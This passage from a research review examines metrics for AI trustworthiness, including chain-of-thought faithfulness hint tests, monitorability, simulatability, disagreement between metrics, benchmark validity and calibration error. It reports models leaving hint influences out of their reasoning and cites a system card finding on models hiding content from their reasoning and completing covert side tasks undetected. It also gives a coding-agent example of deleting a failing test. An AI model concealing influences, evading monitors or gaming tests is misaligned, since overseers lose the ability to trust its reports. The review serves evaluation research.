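Young traces most of the disagreement to two ideas of what it means to acknowledge a hint. In a typical case, the model writes that the professor suggested B, then says that it analysed the chemistry and also arrived at B. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement because the reasoning mentions the professor, whereas Sonnet rejects it because the reasoning doesn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

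Young considers both readings defensible. The stricter one seems better as a test of faithfulness, because the model gave a different answer without the professor's opinion, so its claim to have agreed independently is probably false. But a mention may be enough for a person checking the model's work, who would at least learn that the prompt contained a professor's opinion and could run the question again without it.

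The pipeline doesn't apply either standard consistently. Its judges had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint, but they saw only the cases with no keyword match, so they could only raise the total. They also saw at most 4,000 characters of each chain, and some of the models regularly wrote several times that much. Sonnet counted a vague reference to the "expected format" as acknowledging the metadata hint, which helps explain why it gave the higher acknowledgement rate for that hint. Young had no human labels to check any of the methods against.

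The choice of method also changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the pipeline (98.9 per cent) but seventh under Sonnet (68.3 per cent), while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth (71.9 per cent) to third (81.0 per cent). The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.67, but with so few models the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.90.

A single rate per model also hides the mix of hints behind it. According to Sonnet, Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4 per cent of the grader hints that changed its answer but only 24.2 per cent of the professor hints that did. Its overall score therefore depends partly on which hints change its answers. If grader hints changed a model's answers less often and professor hints changed them just as often as before, the model would appear to become less faithful.

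The result also depends on which part of the output the tester checks. Reasoning models write a chain of thought and then a final answer for the user, which may include a short explanation. In a rougher keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its chains and in none of its answers.

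DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Chen and colleagues' study. In Young's study, it scored 74.8 per cent when Sonnet did the scoring, 91.6 per cent with a keyword search and 94.8 per cent with the pipeline. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the two studies, and the scoring methods differed, so nobody can tell how much each factor contributed. Still, the lowest and highest figures would lead readers to opposite conclusions about whether to rely on the model's reasoning.

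### Does an omission prove unfaithfulness?

Suppose everyone agreed on which chains fail to mention the hint. The test's usual interpretation would still need a further argument:

1. The model gave a different answer without the hint, so the hint was a cause of its answer.
2. The written reasoning does not mention the hint.
3. A faithful explanation mentions every important cause of the answer.
4. The written reasoning is therefore unfaithful.

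Zaman and Srivastava's critique appeared in December 2025 and at the ACL conference the following July. They reject the assumption that a faithful explanation must mention every important cause. A language model's computation is spread across a huge number of internal values, and a few paragraphs of English could not describe all of it. An explanation can therefore leave out a real influence and still describe the rest of the process accurately. They call this incompleteness and argue that the hint test misclassifies it as unfaithfulness.

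An essay from 2024, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, had already pointed out that people leave things out in the same way. Nobody expects a person to list every influence on a difficult decision, partly because the person doesn't know them all. (The essay's author later marked its account of Turpin and colleagues' experiment as incorrect, but kept the conclusion.)

If omission and unfaithfulness are different, some chains that fail the hint test should pass other tests, and Zaman and Srivastava found that many did. In many settings, replacing the whole chain with three dots changed the model's answer in more than 20 per cent of the cases that failed the hint test, and in up to 60 per cent for one small Llama model. Unlearning a single reasoning step changed the Llama model's answer in at least half of the cases where they could apply the method.

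These results show that the metrics disagree, but not that the hint test is the inaccurate one. The version of the three-dots test used here recorded only whether the answer changed, and it did no better than chance in one of Zaman and Srivastava's earlier experiments. The unlearning score also rises when researchers erase irrelevant text, as the previous section described.

### More attempts, more mentions

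Zaman and Srivastava's second argument is that a model which leaves out a hint in one attempt may mention it in another. They sampled 128 responses to each question and calculated a new score, faithful@k, which estimates the probability that at least one of k responses mentions the hint:

faithful@k = average over questions of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here n is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

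With the professor's hint, Gemma 3, a small Google model, scored close to 0.9 at 16 attempts. Two Llama models improved more slowly and stayed below 0.5. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata tags or consisted of black squares marking the suggested answer.

A model can score about 0.9 on faithful@16 even if it rarely acknowledges the hint. Suppose 40 responses to a question switch to the hinted answer and 4 of them mention the hint. Faithful@16 is then 0.88, but an auditor, who usually reads one explanation, would have only a 10 per cent chance of seeing the hint mentioned.

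Zaman and Srivastava respond to the objection that the score amounts to cherry-picking the best responses by noting that it rises steadily with more attempts, and for some hints but not others. The steady rise is weak evidence, because for a fixed set of questions the score can't fall with more attempts, whatever the reason for the omissions. The difference between hints is better evidence. They argue that if mentions were just luck, the score should rise in a similar way for every hint. But the score would also stay nearly flat if each response had a very low chance of mentioning the hint. At a 0.2 per cent chance per response, it would reach only about 3 per cent after 16 attempts.

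The LLM judge that detected mentions was also inaccurate. Compared with human labels, it had a precision of 36 per cent and a recall of 31 per cent, so most of the mentions it reported were false and it missed most of the real ones. False reports add up over repeated attempts, because a single reported mention is enough to count. A judge that wrongly reported a mention in 5 per cent of responses would produce a score of 56 per cent at 16 attempts, even if the model never mentioned the hint. The flat curves suggest that the judge didn't make mistakes this often for every hint, but it might have for the professor's. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the three-dots and unlearning tests using only chains with no hint-related words, and their findings held, but this check did not cover faithful@k.

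They also suggest that tight length limits cause much of the apparent unfaithfulness. Their experiment gave the models more attempts but didn't raise the length limit on each one, so it doesn't test this directly. Chen and colleagues found that the chains that didn't acknowledge the hint were longer than those that did, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

### Influence that passes through the reasoning

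The third argument concerns a common suspicion about written reasoning, that the model settles on the hinted answer first and then writes something to justify it. If so, the text should have no effect on the answer. Zaman and Srivastava tested this with causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a hint into a direct part and a part that works through the reasoning:

Direct effect = p(question with hint, original reasoning) − p(question, original reasoning)

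Indirect effect = p(question, reasoning written under the hint) − p(question, original reasoning)

Each p is the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer. In an invented example, a model without the hint gives C a probability of 0.10. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises this to 0.35, a direct effect of 0.25. Leaving out the hint but using the reasoning the model wrote when it saw the hint raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.30. That reasoning pushes the model towards C even though the prompt doesn't mention the professor.

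With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, though it was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the direct effect. The direct effect was mostly larger when metadata tags gave the answer away, while the indirect effect was mostly larger when the hint was the black squares. Results for two larger models were more mixed. For one of them, Qwen3-32B, reasoning written under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

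This is good evidence that the reasoning often influences the answer, but not that it accurately describes where the answer came from. For example, an applicant's postcode might lead a lending model to write three paragraphs about unstable income, and those paragraphs might then lead it to reject the loan. The indirect effect would be large because the text helped cause the decision, but the applicant would still be misled about why the bank refused.

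### Why omissions matter for oversight

Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that discloses all the relevant causes of a conclusion, because only then can people use it to understand or predict the model's behaviour. They don't require it to match the internal computation one-to-one, so the fact that English can't describe every internal value is not an objection to their definition. A hint that changes the answer is a relevant cause, so a faithful explanation has to disclose it.

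They also show that people rely on written reasoning in this way. In a sample of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, they estimate that 244 treated the chain as a way of interpreting the model. The share was higher in medical AI (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous systems (17 of 27). If a model bases a diagnosis on a label in the corner of the scan, a radiologist reading its reasons needs to know that, whether researchers call the omission unfaithful or incomplete.

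Zaman and Srivastava concede much of this. They describe the hint test as a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence, but object to treating it as a measure of faithfulness in general. This seems right, and it limits what both good and bad results can show. A model could learn to mention professors and answer keys whenever they appear without mentioning subtler influences. Models already seem to be selective. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

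### Monitorability

One proposed successor, monitorability, doesn't require a full account of the model's reasoning. It is how well someone who reads the reasoning can detect a particular kind of behaviour, such as cheating on a task. If a coding agent plans to delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug, the written reasoning must reveal that plan, but it can omit why the agent chose one variable name over another. Young credits Baker and colleagues with arguing that written reasoning can be very informative in this sense even when it is not strictly faithful.

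According to Young, Meek and colleagues found that a model can also look faithful but be hard to monitor if it omits key factors, and that monitorability varies sharply between model families. The measure also has a gap, because reasoning that reveals what a model is about to do may still conceal why. The motive matters if it would lead to something worse in another situation.

### Predicting behaviour from explanations

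Another successor addresses a practical problem with the hint test, which only works on models that follow hints. In 2026, Mayne, Kang and colleagues reported that the most advanced models no longer do so reliably, which they call the vanishing signal problem. If a model switches its answer in only 5 of 500 cases, its faithfulness rate is based on those 5, which are probably unusual. But the open models in Young's study, which ran in February and March 2026, still followed about a third of the written hints.

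Mayne and colleagues instead measure whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on a related input. If a model says a patient probably doesn't have heart disease and gives the patient's age as the main reason, an observer can predict how its answer would change for a patient of a different age. The researchers then run the model on that case. Their score, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

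Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers correctly predict 70 per cent of a model's decisions from its answers alone and 79 per cent when they also see its explanations, the gain is the share of errors removed, 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. The test used 7,000 pairs of questions and five language models as observers. All 18 models tested had a significant gain, and the best explanations removed up to a third of the observers' errors.

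Because observers predict answers to different questions, this score avoids the problem that left simulatability at chance in the diagnosticity tests.

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, whether or not it describes the model. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more, even when the substitutes came from stronger models. This suggests that the explanations contain information about the model that wrote them, though some of it may be general knowledge the model learned about itself in training rather than an account of the particular decision.

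Because the score is an average, it is poorly suited to detecting rare but serious omissions. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that it would not actively cause harm, then chose the harmful action when the researchers swapped the genders of the people involved. Its explanations never mentioned gender. If a hidden influence like this affects one decision in a hundred, it will barely change the average gain. A hint test for that influence would be more likely to catch it, provided the tester already suspected gender.

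### What developers report

System cards, in which developers describe the tests they ran on a new model, show whether a metric is still in use. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) states that Anthropic had no viable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness. The company's best earlier tests, including those of Chen and colleagues, relied on subtle misbehaviour that recent models seldom showed, so the results were no longer meaningful.

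Anthropic stopped reporting the hint test because it had too few cases to score, not because the test had been refuted. Zaman and Srivastava published their critique later. Anthropic still expected the model's reasoning to be reasonably faithful, because staff who reviewed transcripts had not found reasoning that was clearly misleading about what the model did next. Reviewers can catch reasoning that contradicts the model's behaviour, but they are much less likely to catch an influence that the reasoning never mentions, which is what the hint test was meant to detect.

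By late 2026, Anthropic had shifted its emphasis towards monitorability. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has a section on "chain-of-thought controllability" but none devoted to reasoning faithfulness. The controllability section is in a chapter on abilities that could help a model evade safeguards. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models the company had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The evidence is weak because a model that can keep something out of its reasoning when a tester tells it to may not do so in ordinary use.

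## Disagreement between metrics

Metrics of the same property often give different results, as the hint test and the three-dots test did on the same chains of thought. When two metrics disagree, one or both may be wrong, or each may accurately measure a different part of the property. The scores may also be noisy. If repeating each test gave scores that correlated at only 0.5 with the first set, two metrics of exactly the same property would also correlate at only about 0.5.

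The conflict alone can't show which of these is true. Agreement is ambiguous too, because two metrics can share a flaw.

### Reading a rank correlation

Most comparisons use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two metrics order the models and ignores the scores themselves. In this invented example, three metrics rank five models by faithfulness, with 1 as the most faithful.

| Model | Metric X | Metric Y | Metric Z |
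|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 3 |

When there are no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A ρ of 1 means the two metrics rank the models in the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and a value near 0 means the orders are unrelated. For X and Y, the differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. For X and Z, Σd² is 22 and ρ is 1 − 132/120 = −0.1. Someone choosing by X would pick model A, which Z ranks fourth.

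Two metrics that ordered five models at random would reach a correlation of 0.8 or higher about one time in 15, so a correlation that high is only limited evidence that the metrics are related. Agreement between X and Y also doesn't show that Z is wrong. If X and Y both work by deleting words, they may agree because damaged sentences affect both scores in the same way.

### Conflicting metrics for tabular data

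Researchers ran into this problem before most of the chain-of-thought metrics existed. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, studied small models that classify rows of a table, for example by sorting emails into spam and non-spam. An explanation for such a model gives each column an importance score. Barr and colleagues generated explanations with three standard methods in four versions each, added a set of random scores, and ranked all 13 with three faithfulness metrics:

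- Prediction gap adds noise to the columns that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves.
- Ablation disturbs the columns in the explanation's order of importance and tracks how quickly the model's performance falls.
- Bottleneck distance leaves the input alone. It compares the overall shape of each set of explanations with the others, and the set most like the rest gets the best score.

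The three metrics' rankings showed little agreement. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that bottleneck distance is weak when most of the candidates are poor, because the one that most resembles the others will probably be poor too.

To find out which metrics were at fault, the researchers tested them on artificial data and a simple model whose formula gives the exact contribution of each column. They then shuffled these correct explanations among a growing share of the rows. A working metric's score should get steadily worse as that share grows, but only ablation's did. Bottleneck distance hardly changed until they had shuffled half the rows, and prediction gap did not change in a consistent direction.

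Prediction gap even gave different rankings under different settings. The tester chooses how many of the top columns to disturb, and on the spam data this choice determined which explanation ranked first. One version of an explanation method came first with up to 11 columns, another with 12 to 41, and a third with more than 41. With one kind of noise, random scores beat one of the real explanations. Two metrics based on the same idea can therefore disagree because of a setting.

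None of these models was a language model, and a single test on artificial data supports ablation only modestly. But without that test, Barr and colleagues would have had no way to choose between the three conflicting rankings.

### Similar methods and different methods

Psychologists had faced the same difficulty with personality and intelligence tests. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) argued that every test score is affected by both the property being measured and the method used to measure it. The paper recommended measuring at least two properties, each with at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Convergent validity requires that measures of the same property agree across different methods. Ideally, these measures also correlate more strongly than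 measures of different properties that share a method.

Many well-known tests failed to agree with other measures of the same trait. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. Courtesy ratings correlated at 0.74 with honesty ratings, but at only 0.13 with the word-association scores for courtesy. The children may have given classmates they liked high marks for everything.

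Campbell and Fiske describe reliability and validity as two ends of a scale. Agreement between nearly identical methods is evidence of reliability, and agreement between very different methods is evidence of validity. Some of the reported agreement between faithfulness metrics is close to the reliability end. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), a study of written reasoning in several languages, compared three ways of measuring how much an intervention changes a model's prediction. Two of them ranked the model's responses almost identically, with Spearman correlations of 0.92 to 1.00. But one is the change in a probability and the other is the change in its logarithm, so both are calculated from the same two probabilities. Their agreement shows that the study's conclusions don't depend on which of the two is used, but it doesn't show that either measures faithfulness.

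Metrics with less similar methods agree much less. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) introduced a metric that tests whether certain internal features drive a model's answer. In a small comparison on one Llama model, it correlated at about 0.10 with metrics that alter the text, at 0.25 with the unlearning method, and at 0.30 with a metric based on the model's internal circuits. The paper describes these weak correlations as expected because the metrics measure different aspects of faithfulness. This may be right, but random scores would also correlate weakly with the other metrics.

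Campbell and Fiske asked only for "some convergence, not complete congruence", so a modest correlation between two metrics isn't a failure in itself. But researchers could defend any metric that correlates weakly with another by saying that the two measure separate dimensions. Those who give this explanation should therefore name the dimensions beforehand and show that two different metrics of the same dimension agree.

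Sometimes metrics disagree because of how they work. Zaman and Srivastava could use the unlearning method only where a model gave the same answer with and without its written reasoning, but reasoning passes the three-dots test only if replacing it with three dots changes the answer. Since three dots are nearly the same as no reasoning, the three-dots test should reject most of the reasoning that the unlearning method can score. Gemma 3 also tended to do better than the Llama models on the three-dots test but worse on unlearning.

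### Training on one metric and scoring on another

Comparing scores on a fixed set of explanations shows whether two metrics move together, but not why. A more active test is to train a model to do better on one metric and see whether its scores on the others improve. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, built a framework called FaithMATE to do this, in four steps:

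1. Have the model write several chains of thought for each question.
2. Score them all with one metric, and pick out the highest and lowest.
3. Train the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one.
4. Score the trained model's new chains with every metric, and subtract the original model's scores.

The study used three open models, Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA on science and LogiQA on logic. The six metrics were Early Answering, Adding Mistakes, Paraphrasing, Filler Tokens, CC-SHAP and unlearning. CC-SHAP was too slow to train on, so the study used it only for scoring. It left out the hint test because the results depend heavily on how the tester decides whether a model has acknowledged the hint.

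The table gives some of Llama's results on OpenBookQA. Higher is better in the first three score columns, and closer to zero is better for Paraphrasing.

| Trained on | Early Answering | Adding Mistakes | Filler Tokens | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Early Answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
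| Filler Tokens | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

Training on Filler Tokens improved the Early Answering score more than training on Early Answering itself did, which suggests the two metrics have a lot in common. Training on Adding Mistakes nearly doubled the Adding Mistakes score but slightly lowered the Early Answering score and worsened the Paraphrasing score.

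Across all three models, training on one of these four metrics improved another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If the metrics were unrelated, about half the cases would improve by chance. Early Answering and Filler Tokens, which also did best in the diagnosticity tests, improved most often when the training target was a different metric (28 of 36 cases each). Paraphrasing improved in only 19 of 36, and its score fell in 8 of the 12 cases where the target was Adding Mistakes.

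Sun and colleagues suggest that the conflict arises because models score well on Paraphrasing when their answers stay the same, and on the other three when their answers change. A model whose answer depends on the exact text would do well on those three and badly on Paraphrasing. Faithful reasoning should pass both kinds of test, so a developer who reports only a gain on Adding Mistakes may be leaving out a loss on Paraphrasing.

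Transfer between the text-altering metrics and unlearning was more common. Training on a text-altering metric improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases (83 per cent). Training on unlearning improved the other metrics in 47 of 55 (85 per cent), not counting one training run on LogiQA that Sun and colleagues excluded. These rates are nearly equal, so the sizes of the gains are better evidence for their conclusion that unlearning is the more dependable target. Training on a text-altering metric produced between about a fifth and four-fifths of the unlearning gain from direct training, depending on the metric and the dataset.

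Higher accuracy after training is unlikely to be the main reason that gains on one metric transferred to others. Accuracy rose in every case on OpenBookQA, by an average of 6 to 8 per cent, but barely changed on LogiQA. Yet gains transferred between the four text-altering metrics slightly more often on LogiQA.

The metrics seem to measure something in common, but it may not be faithfulness. Training could have made answers depend more on the written text without making the text a more accurate account of how the model reached them. Sun and colleagues state that they measured agreement between the metrics under training and did not verify that any of them is valid.

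### Benchmarks with the same label

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison of this kind, tests 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Of these benchmarks, 17 test capabilities such as reasoning, and 39 test safety properties such as refusing harmful requests. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about trustworthiness metrics. Because benchmark papers describe what they aim to measure in many different ways, the study groups similar targets under shared labels.

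The analysis excluded four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four more whose rankings depended on whether models followed the answer format. On one of those last four, models were told to reply with a single word, but 52 questions needed two-word answers, such as "west north" for a route to the garden. Of the 53 models, 47 got all 52 wrong.

Desai and colleagues ranked the models on each of the remaining 48 benchmarks and calculated the Spearman correlation between every pair of benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same capability agreed fairly consistently. The average correlation between benchmarks for the same safety property was 0.29 lower. Many pairs of benchmarks for refusal, for bias and for safety detection (recognising unsafe text) had correlations near or below zero, so a model could rank high on one bias benchmark and low on another.

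Their analysis of individual questions supports the same conclusion. They tested whether one underlying ability score per model could predict its results on two benchmarks, or whether each benchmark needed a separate score. Separate scores raised the AUROC of the predictions by an average of 0.012 for pairs that tested the same capability and 0.032 for pairs that tested the same safety property.

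Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. They give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up five signs, including heart rate and breathing. The signs need not correlate with one another for the total to be useful. "Bias" may be similar, since a model could stereotype people by gender in stories but treat loan applicants equally. In that case the benchmarks measure different things under one name, and the problem is how people interpret them. A company that reports a good result on one of them has not shown that its model is unbiased in general.

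By contrast, capability benchmarks with different labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, correlated as strongly as those with the same label, except for summarisation. High agreement among reasoning benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that they measure reasoning in particular.

### The effect of the scoring format

Desai and colleagues also tested whether benchmarks agree because they share a method, as Campbell and Fiske would have suspected. Using the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they predicted the correlation between two benchmarks from whether the pair shared a label and whether it shared a scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, free text matched to an exact answer, and free text scored by an LLM judge. Shared format had a coefficient of 0.275, about twice the 0.138 for a shared label. When they grouped the formats into only two categories, scored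 by an LLM judge or not, the coefficient for shared format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for a shared label fell to −0.058.

This result is weaker than it appears from the figures, because format and label overlap heavily in the sample. Of the 48 benchmarks, every one scored by an LLM judge tested either refusal or refusing too much, so the LLM-judged benchmarks and the benchmarks about refusal are nearly the same set. The clearest exception is a multiple-choice test of refusal. Its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice benchmarks more than those of other refusal benchmarks, but a single exception does little to show whether format or label explains the result. Campbell and Fiske's design requires testing every property in every format, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks don't do this.

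Their comparison of bias benchmarks comes closer to that design, because several of these benchmarks test both gender and race. If gender bias is a single property, two different benchmarks of it should rank models similarly. But scores for gender and race from the same benchmark correlated far more strongly than scores for the same type of bias from different benchmarks, with an average difference of 0.72 between the correlations. The design of each benchmark explains this better than a tendency for models that stereotype by gender to also stereotype by race, because that tendency should make the correlations between different benchmarks high as well.

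### A bias benchmark that tracks reasoning

BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, consists of questions about short social situations. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be bad at recognizing when information is missing.

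To check individual benchmarks like this one, Desai and colleagues devised a relabelling test. For BBQ accuracy, the statistic is

Relabelling statistic = average |ρ| with reasoning benchmarks − average |ρ| with other bias benchmarks

The bars mean the sign of each correlation is ignored. A positive result means the benchmark behaves more like a test of reasoning than like the other tests of bias. For BBQ accuracy, the statistic was 0.15, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.23.

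Developers rely on BBQ accuracy to measure bias. It was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, and it was one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. A rise in the score from one model to the next may reflect better reasoning and no change in bias.

This result needs caution because the test depends on the other bias benchmarks, which agree so little with one another that even a perfectly valid bias benchmark might correlate weakly with them. A modest link to reasoning would then be enough to produce a positive statistic. BBQ also combines ambiguous questions with clear versions in which the text supplies the answer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that general capability had a correlation of 0.77 with scores on the clear versions and −0.37 with scores on the ambiguous ones. The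 accuracy figure in Desai and colleagues' study averages the two, so the clear questions may account for much of its link to reasoning. Reporting the two scores separately would be an easy improvement.

Ignoring the sign of a correlation can also mislead. In the fairness test from the DecodingTrust collection, models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, race and education, and are penalised for differences between groups. The test's relabelling statistic for knowledge was 0.14, but the correlation was negative. Desai and colleagues suggest that models which know more about real inequality may reproduce it in their predictions and score worse. Knowledge does seem to affect the score, though the benchmark isn't a test of knowledge in the ordinary sense.

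At least one benchmark, OR-Bench, passes the relabelling test. It measures over-refusal, which is when a model refuses a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Its statistics for reasoning, knowledge and comprehension were all between −0.62 and −0.52, so its existing label fits much better than any of those.

Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks also measured different things, as their designers intended. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect refusal score, and over-refusal benchmarks exist to catch it. The average correlation between the two kinds was −0.42, with higher scores meaning better behaviour on both. The correlation is negative because a more cautious model tends to gain on one and lose on the other, but it is far enough from −1 that reporting both scores gives readers information that neither contains alone.

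The main findings held when Desai and colleagues analysed models released before and after October 2024 separately. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was 0.21 for the older models and 0.38 for the newer ones, so the gap doesn't seem to be shrinking as models improve.

### General ability as a common cause

Two safety benchmarks can also agree because both reward more capable models. To measure how common this is, Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks and put them on a common scale. As each model's capability score, they used the weighted combination that varied most between models, which accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in those scores. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark.

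About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral norms, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA. These are about as high as the correlation between maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams (0.82). More capable models tended to do worse on a test of sycophancy (−0.67). Two calibration scores differed widely, with one correlating at 0.96 with accuracy and the other at 0.20.

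Campbell and Fiske describe an early case of the same problem. A social intelligence test from the 1930s had sections on remembering faces, humour and recognising people's moods. Scores on these sections correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching sections of a general test of mental alertness. The test therefore gave little evidence of a separate social ability.

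A benchmark can still be valid if its scores correlate highly with capability. More capable models may know more about ethics, and a valid test of that knowledge would then track capability. But the correlation does undermine the claim that a higher score reflects work on safety in particular. Ren and colleagues call the practice of making such claims safetywashing. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

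Researchers can check how much of an agreement is due to general ability with a partial correlation, which estimates how strongly two benchmarks would correlate among equally capable models:

Partial ρ = (ρ₁₂ − ρ₁c × ρ₂c) / √((1 − ρ₁c²) × (1 − ρ₂c²))

Here ρ₁₂ is the correlation between the two benchmarks, and ρ₁c and ρ₂c are their correlations with capability. Suppose two honesty benchmarks correlate at 0.64 with each other and at 0.80 with capability. The numerator is 0.64 − 0.80 × 0.80 = 0, so general ability could account for all of their agreement. If they correlated at 0.75 with each other, the result would be 0.11 / 0.36, or about 0.31, and some agreement would remain unexplained. Desai and colleagues did not make this kind of adjustment but recommend it for future work.

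The choice of models affects all of these figures. The models in Ren and colleagues' study ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of early 2024. Almost any test that requires a model to understand the question will rank the strongest above the weakest, which raises the correlations. A correlation across such a wide range is little evidence of whether a benchmark can distinguish two leading models of similar ability, which is what a company choosing between them needs to know.

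## Why calibration error is still used despite known faults

Calibration has one dominant metric, so researchers argue more about whether to keep it than about which score to believe. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls expected calibration error (ECE) the most common calibration measure in deep learning. Critics have documented its faults since at least 2019, and some papers list those faults but still report the score.

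### Computing the score

To calculate ECE, a tester needs a confidence and a right-or-wrong mark for every answer. The tester sorts the answers by confidence into bins, often ten or fifteen of equal width, so that one bin might hold every answer with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7. The score is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

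Here n is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, acc_b is the share of those that are correct, and conf_b is their average confidence. A perfect score is 0.

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 700 right. Model A states a confidence of 0.70 every time. Model B states 0.95 on 600 answers, of which 90 per cent are correct, and 0.55 on the other 400, of which 40 per cent are correct.

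ECE of A = |0.70 − 0.70| = 0

ECE of B = 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.40 − 0.55| = 0.09

Model A has the lower calibration error, although its confidence doesn't help anyone find mistakes. A reviewer with time to check 400 answers could find 240 of Model B's 300 errors by checking its low-confidence answers. With Model A, the reviewer would have to pick answers at random and would find about 120 errors.

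Two other scores favour Model B. AUROC here measures how often a correct answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.09 |
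| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The Brier score favours Model B because it rewards both calibration and separating easy questions from hard ones. For Model B, miscalibration adds 0.01 to the score and the separation subtracts 0.06. Both terms are zero for Model A.

Model A's low ECE is correct, because the model is right 70 per cent of the time when it states 70 per cent. But a low ECE does not show that the confidence is useful. Model B's fault is also easier to fix. If its developer replaces confidence values of 0.95 with 0.90 and 0.55 with 0.40, its ECE falls to 0 and its AUROC stays at 0.79. Adjusting Model A's confidence values in this way would not make them informative.

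Real models produce similar conflicts. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, tested a small Llama model on reading-comprehension questions. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.124 and an AUROC of only 0.573. A measure of how far five repeated answers agreed had a worse ECE, 0.149, but a much better AUROC, 0.758. (The first pair of scores came from 638 questions and the second from 310.)

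The model's stated confidence averaged about 98 per cent on these questions, and it got 87 per cent right. On school maths problems, its confidence averaged 99 per cent, but it got only 65 per cent right, and its ECE rose to 0.335. Its confidence was almost the same on both tasks, so most of the difference in ECE came from the difficulty of the questions.

### Bins and sample sizes

ECE also depends on where the tester puts the boundaries between bins. Suppose a model states 0.62 on 100 answers and gets 50 right, then states 0.68 on another 100 and gets 80 right. With ten equal bins, all 200 answers fall in the same bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so the ECE is 0. With twenty bins, a boundary at 0.65 separates the two groups and the ECE is 0.12. In the wider bin, overconfidence in the first group cancels underconfidence in the second.

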